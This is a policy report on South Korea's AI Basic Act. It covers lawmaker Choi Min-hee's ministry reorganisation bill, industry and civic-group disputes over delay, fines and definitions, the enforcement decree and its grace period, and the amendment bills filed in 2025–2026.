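On 16 April 2025, seven weeks before the election that returned her party to power, Choi proposed an amendment to the Government Organization Act, the law that sets out South Korea's ministries. Her bill would have added artificial intelligence to the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT and given its minister the rank of deputy prime minister to coordinate AI and science policy across the government. It would also have moved the ministry's broadcasting duties to the Korea Communications Commission and created an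 agency to run the postal service, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chairperson Choi Min-hee of the Science and Technology Committee Proposes Bill*.

Choi argued that broadcasting policy and AI and science policy are "fundamentally different in nature". She wanted the commission to take full responsibility for broadcasting while the ministry concentrated on promoting AI and science industries.

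The higher rank addressed a problem she had raised in her AI bill of November 2024, that AI policy was scattered across ministries. A science minister who was also a deputy prime minister would have had more weight in disputes such as the one with the culture ministry over training data.

Choi Min-hee's argument resembles the one Choi Su-jin of the People Power Party had made in August 2024 for splitting the committee. However, Choi Min-hee's bill would have separated broadcasting from AI only within the government. Her committee oversaw both the ministry and the commission, so the same lawmakers would still have handled both subjects.

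In her quoted remarks, Choi did not mention how the bill would also have affected enforcement. It would have given the ministry, which enforces the Act, more power and a stronger focus on promotion, which is close to the opposite of the independent regulator that civic groups wanted.

The new government's reorganisation in October 2025 included the main parts of this plan. The science minister became a deputy prime minister, and a new Broadcasting, Media and Communications Commission replaced the old regulator. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that by April 2026 the commission was dealing with the reauthorisation of pay-TV companies as well as terrestrial broadcasters. The government did not add AI to the ministry's name, which still appears as the Ministry of Science and ICT in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's 2026 article list for the amended Act. The overlap does not prove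 that the government took these ideas from Choi.

### Industry's case for delay

On 25 February 2025, about a month after the government promulgated the Act, the committee held a public hearing on AI. Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, said the promotion measures should start first. Park wanted the regulatory parts to follow in phases, with a grace period of two to three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. Park's reason was that South Korea would be the first country to put such a law fully into effect. This was a fair point, since the European Union had legislated earlier but was introducing its rules in stages.

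Choi Kyung-jin, the law professor who had also testified in September 2024, said that terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" were too uncertain. Park agreed that high-impact AI was hard to define, but worried that detailed rules would make it difficult to respond quickly as the technology changed. The government could not fully satisfy both, because precise criteria would make companies' obligations clearer but would also go out of date sooner.

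Park also wanted the enforcement decree to exempt some AI products from the labelling duty. The industry feared that under the investigation clause, a company could send officials into a rival's offices by filing a false report. The ministry had said it would use the power as little as possible, and Park asked it to make sure that investigations did not infringe companies' rights.

The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, told the committee that South Korea was 1.3 years behind the United States in AI technology, compared with 1.0 year for Europe and 0.9 for China. These figures, which helped the industry's case for more time, came from a survey in March 2024, before either the Korean or the European law was in force, so neither law caused the gap.

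The Asia Business Daily's report of the hearing contains no remark by Choi Min-hee. Park asked for a delay of two to three years, and nothing in the coverage suggests that Choi endorsed or opposed it.

By April the ministry was telling small companies and start-ups that the decree might allow exceptions to investigations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. The companies replied that officials could interpret "exceptions" as they liked unless the decree set out criteria. For small companies, responding to an investigation was a bigger threat than the fine that might follow. One start-up representative said that a single malicious complaint could destroy a small company, because it had no legal team and would have to take staff off their work to respond.

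The start-ups also described a problem with labelling. If a start-up sold AI video-editing software to a film company, the draft decree could be read as requiring the start-up to tell the film company about the AI, while the film company had no duty to tell its audience. If the film company then removed the label, the start-up might still be liable. The start-ups wanted the duty to fall on whichever business was closest to the end user.

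Bae Kyung-hoon, the new government's nominee for science minister, partly supported the industry's request. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision* that, at the confirmation hearing on 14 July 2025, Bae supported revising the Act to suspend its fines before it took effect. This was consistent with Bae's call for minimal standards at the 2024 hearing. The report does not name the lawmaker who asked the question, so it is not evidence of Choi's position.

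Bae's proposal was narrower than Park's. If the Assembly had postponed the Act's regulatory parts, companies would not have had to give their users notices, labels or risk plans until the delay ended. Suspending only the fines would leave those duties in force without a penalty.

### The case for firmer rules

Civic groups thought the Act was too weak even with fines. The law left out their main demands from October 2024, and they continued to argue that it did too little to protect people, according to Seungmin Helen Lee in the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The country's human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably create gaps and loopholes.

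Lee gives the example of Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, Grok could turn ordinary photos of people into sexually explicit ones. At most, the Act would have required a label on such images and imposed a fine of up to 30 million won for leaving it off. The Act is limited in that it gives nothing to the person in the photo, although other laws fill part of the gap. Creating sexually explicit deepfakes with intent to distribute them is punishable by up to five years in prison.

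Critics from opposite sides also agreed that the Act puts too much weight on procedure. Lee reports the complaint that its assessments and documents do little to make the AI itself safe. Kim Sejin and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank wary of regulation, made a similar criticism in their study of the Act, *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025). They expected the labelling rules, the computing threshold and the reporting on high-impact AI to add paperwork without making companies more accountable.

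They disagreed about the remedy. Kim and Omaar wanted the Assembly to amend the Act's structure. Lee wanted the government to phase in enforcement, as the industry had asked, but with higher fines. The EU's maximum fine is 35 million euros, well over a thousand times South Korea's.

Industry and civic groups also both objected to how the terms were defined. In its October 2025 comments on the draft decree, the CCIA (2025), a US technology industry group, said the term for AI businesses was too broad. The industry feared that too many companies would be held responsible, and the CCIA asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build AI into their own services. South Korean civic groups had complained about the same vagueness a year earlier because they feared that nobody would be clearly responsible.

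### What the decree and the grace period settled

The ministry had planned to finish the decree by the end of June 2025. It did not release a first draft until 8 September, and formal consultation on an updated version began on 12 November, ten weeks before the Act took effect. In December, Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups, and 98% said they were not ready to comply. Start-ups have an interest in saying so, but many probably were unready because the rules were still in draft.

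The November version promised that the ministry would impose no fines until at least 22 January 2027, a year after the Act took effect. This achieved what Bae had wanted in July without the legal change Bae had supported. Article 43, on fines, is still in the amended Act. The government can therefore extend the grace period without a vote in the Assembly, and critics of the Act cannot count on a public debate first.

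The grace period also weakens the investigation clause for now, because a company that ignores an order to correct a breach faces no fine until the period ends. That should reassure companies worried about penalties. It helps less for the start-up that feared the cost of responding to a complaint. That start-up needs clear exceptions, and the ministry had said only that it might allow them.

The decree did not add to the Act's list of high-impact AI areas, although the Act allowed it to. The ministry will judge individual systems by how widely people use them, how severe and frequent the risks to fundamental rights are, and the nature of the use. These factors leave the ministry a lot of discretion, and a company may not know whether its system counts as high-impact until it asks. In July 2026, six months after the Act took effect, the industry was still calling the criteria a problem, according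 to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

A company with high-impact AI must publish on its website its plan for reducing risks, its measures to protect users, and contact details for the people in charge. Outsiders can check this information even while fines are suspended.

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, called the September draft "largely an empty shell". In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min argued that the government had postponed the law's penalties and then applied its duties to as few companies as possible. The computing threshold for the safety duties is ten times the European one, so Min expected very few models to reach it. A company that uses another firm's AI doesn't need to take separate measures if the developer has already met its obligations. Foreign companies need a representative in Korea only if they have annual revenue above 1 trillion won, AI revenue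 above 10 billion won or more than a million Korean users.

Min is largely right about penalties but goes too far in treating the grace period as lasting several years. The ministry had not yet set its length and later promised only a minimum of one year, and the duties apply in the meantime. Still, the industry clearly got more of what it wanted than civic groups did. It asked for a grace period of two to three years and got at least one, while civic groups got neither stronger penalties nor a longer list of high-impact uses.

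### The amendments of December 2025

The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, about three weeks before it took effect and while Choi still chaired the committee. According to Shin & Kim, the changes mainly added support for the industry and for people who have difficulty using AI:

- Public bodies must give priority to AI products and services when they buy.
- The state may pay some or all of the cost of AI services for people who struggle to use them.
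- Government agencies may use a state-backed venture fund to support AI start-ups.
- Universities, companies and others may set up AI research institutes with the ministry's permission.

The amendments also require the government to give people who have difficulty using AI a say in policy. The ministry's draft rules of May 2026 defined this group broadly, including jobseekers, farmers and employees of small companies outside the Seoul region as well as disabled people and those over 65. The parts of the amendments that needed detailed rules took effect on 21 July 2026.

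The amended Act's numbering shows three new articles (17-2, 22-2 and 22-3), all in the chapter on technology and industry. The Assembly could have written Bae's suspension of fines into the law but left the matter to the ministry. As chair, Choi had a formal role in the committee's work on the amendments, but there is no known statement by her about them.

### A new chair and thirteen more bills

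Choi's chairmanship covered the first half of the Assembly's four-year term. The second half began on 30 May 2026 (Byun Se-hyun, *국힘 몫 6개 상임위장 선출*, 2026), but the parties again could not agree on committee chairs. On 30 June the Democratic Party nominated Song Gi-heon to succeed her (Park Soo-hyung, *법사위 서영교·과방위 송기헌*, 2026). The Assembly elected 11 chairs that evening without the People Power Party, which was demanding the Legislation and Judiciary Committee (Kim Seung-hyun, *국회, 與 주도로 법사위 서영교 등 11명 상임위원장 선출*, 2026). Choi had been elected in much the same way two years earlier.

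Lawmakers were already trying to change the Act. They filed nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, and An Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, described the main proposals of that summer:

| Lead sponsor | Party | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Democratic Party | Make companies limit in advance what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) may do |
| Lee Hun-ki | Democratic Party | State in the law that developers may train AI on data that is not personal |
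| Kim Woo-young | Democratic Party | Drop the labelling duty for simple editing, such as colour correction |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic Party | Require public bodies to check security before they use AI |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power Party | Make developers add machine-readable labels, and service companies add labels that users can see |
| Kim Sung-won | People Power Party | Let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety |
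| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive Party | Count AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact |

The bills depart from the party lines of 2024, when the People Power Party stressed promotion and the Democratic Party stressed safety. Kim Sung-won's bill would add controls, and Kim Woo-young's would loosen them. Ahn's addresses who should label what, a question start-ups raised in April 2025, and Jeon's would extend the list that the ministry had left unchanged. An does not name Choi as a lead sponsor, though she may have co-signed a bill.

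On 8 September 2026 the committee, now under Song, placed on its agenda 13 bills to amend the Act, according to NewsTomato's *과방위, AI·통신 법안 줄줄이 대기* (2026). They were due to go next to a bill review subcommittee. ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) reported that Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and 11 other lawmakers had filed a separate bill days earlier, which would let people demand an explanation or a review of a decision made by AI. That bill comes closer than the Act does to the right to complain that civic groups requested in 2024.

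With so many bills pending, the government also tried to keep ministries' AI laws consistent. *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다* (Park Jong-jin, 2026) reports that the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy adopted a framework for future AI laws on 6 November. The council's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said ministries would follow it when they wrote or amended their own laws, with the AI Basic Act at the centre, according to Cho Byeo-ri's report for ETNews. Choi's 2025 bill had proposed that the science minister do this kind of coordinating, but here the president's council took the lead.

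Choi is not known to have made any public statement on the Act since she left the chair. In July 2026 she ran for the Democratic Party's Supreme Council, its leadership body. Seoul Shinmun's topic tags for its interview with her included prosecution reform and media reform, but not AI. On 17 September, nine days after the committee took up the 13 bills, she spoke at the first meeting of a party task force that she leads, which is meant to strengthen the media's public role, according to Kwak Young-rae's photo report for iNews24 (2026).
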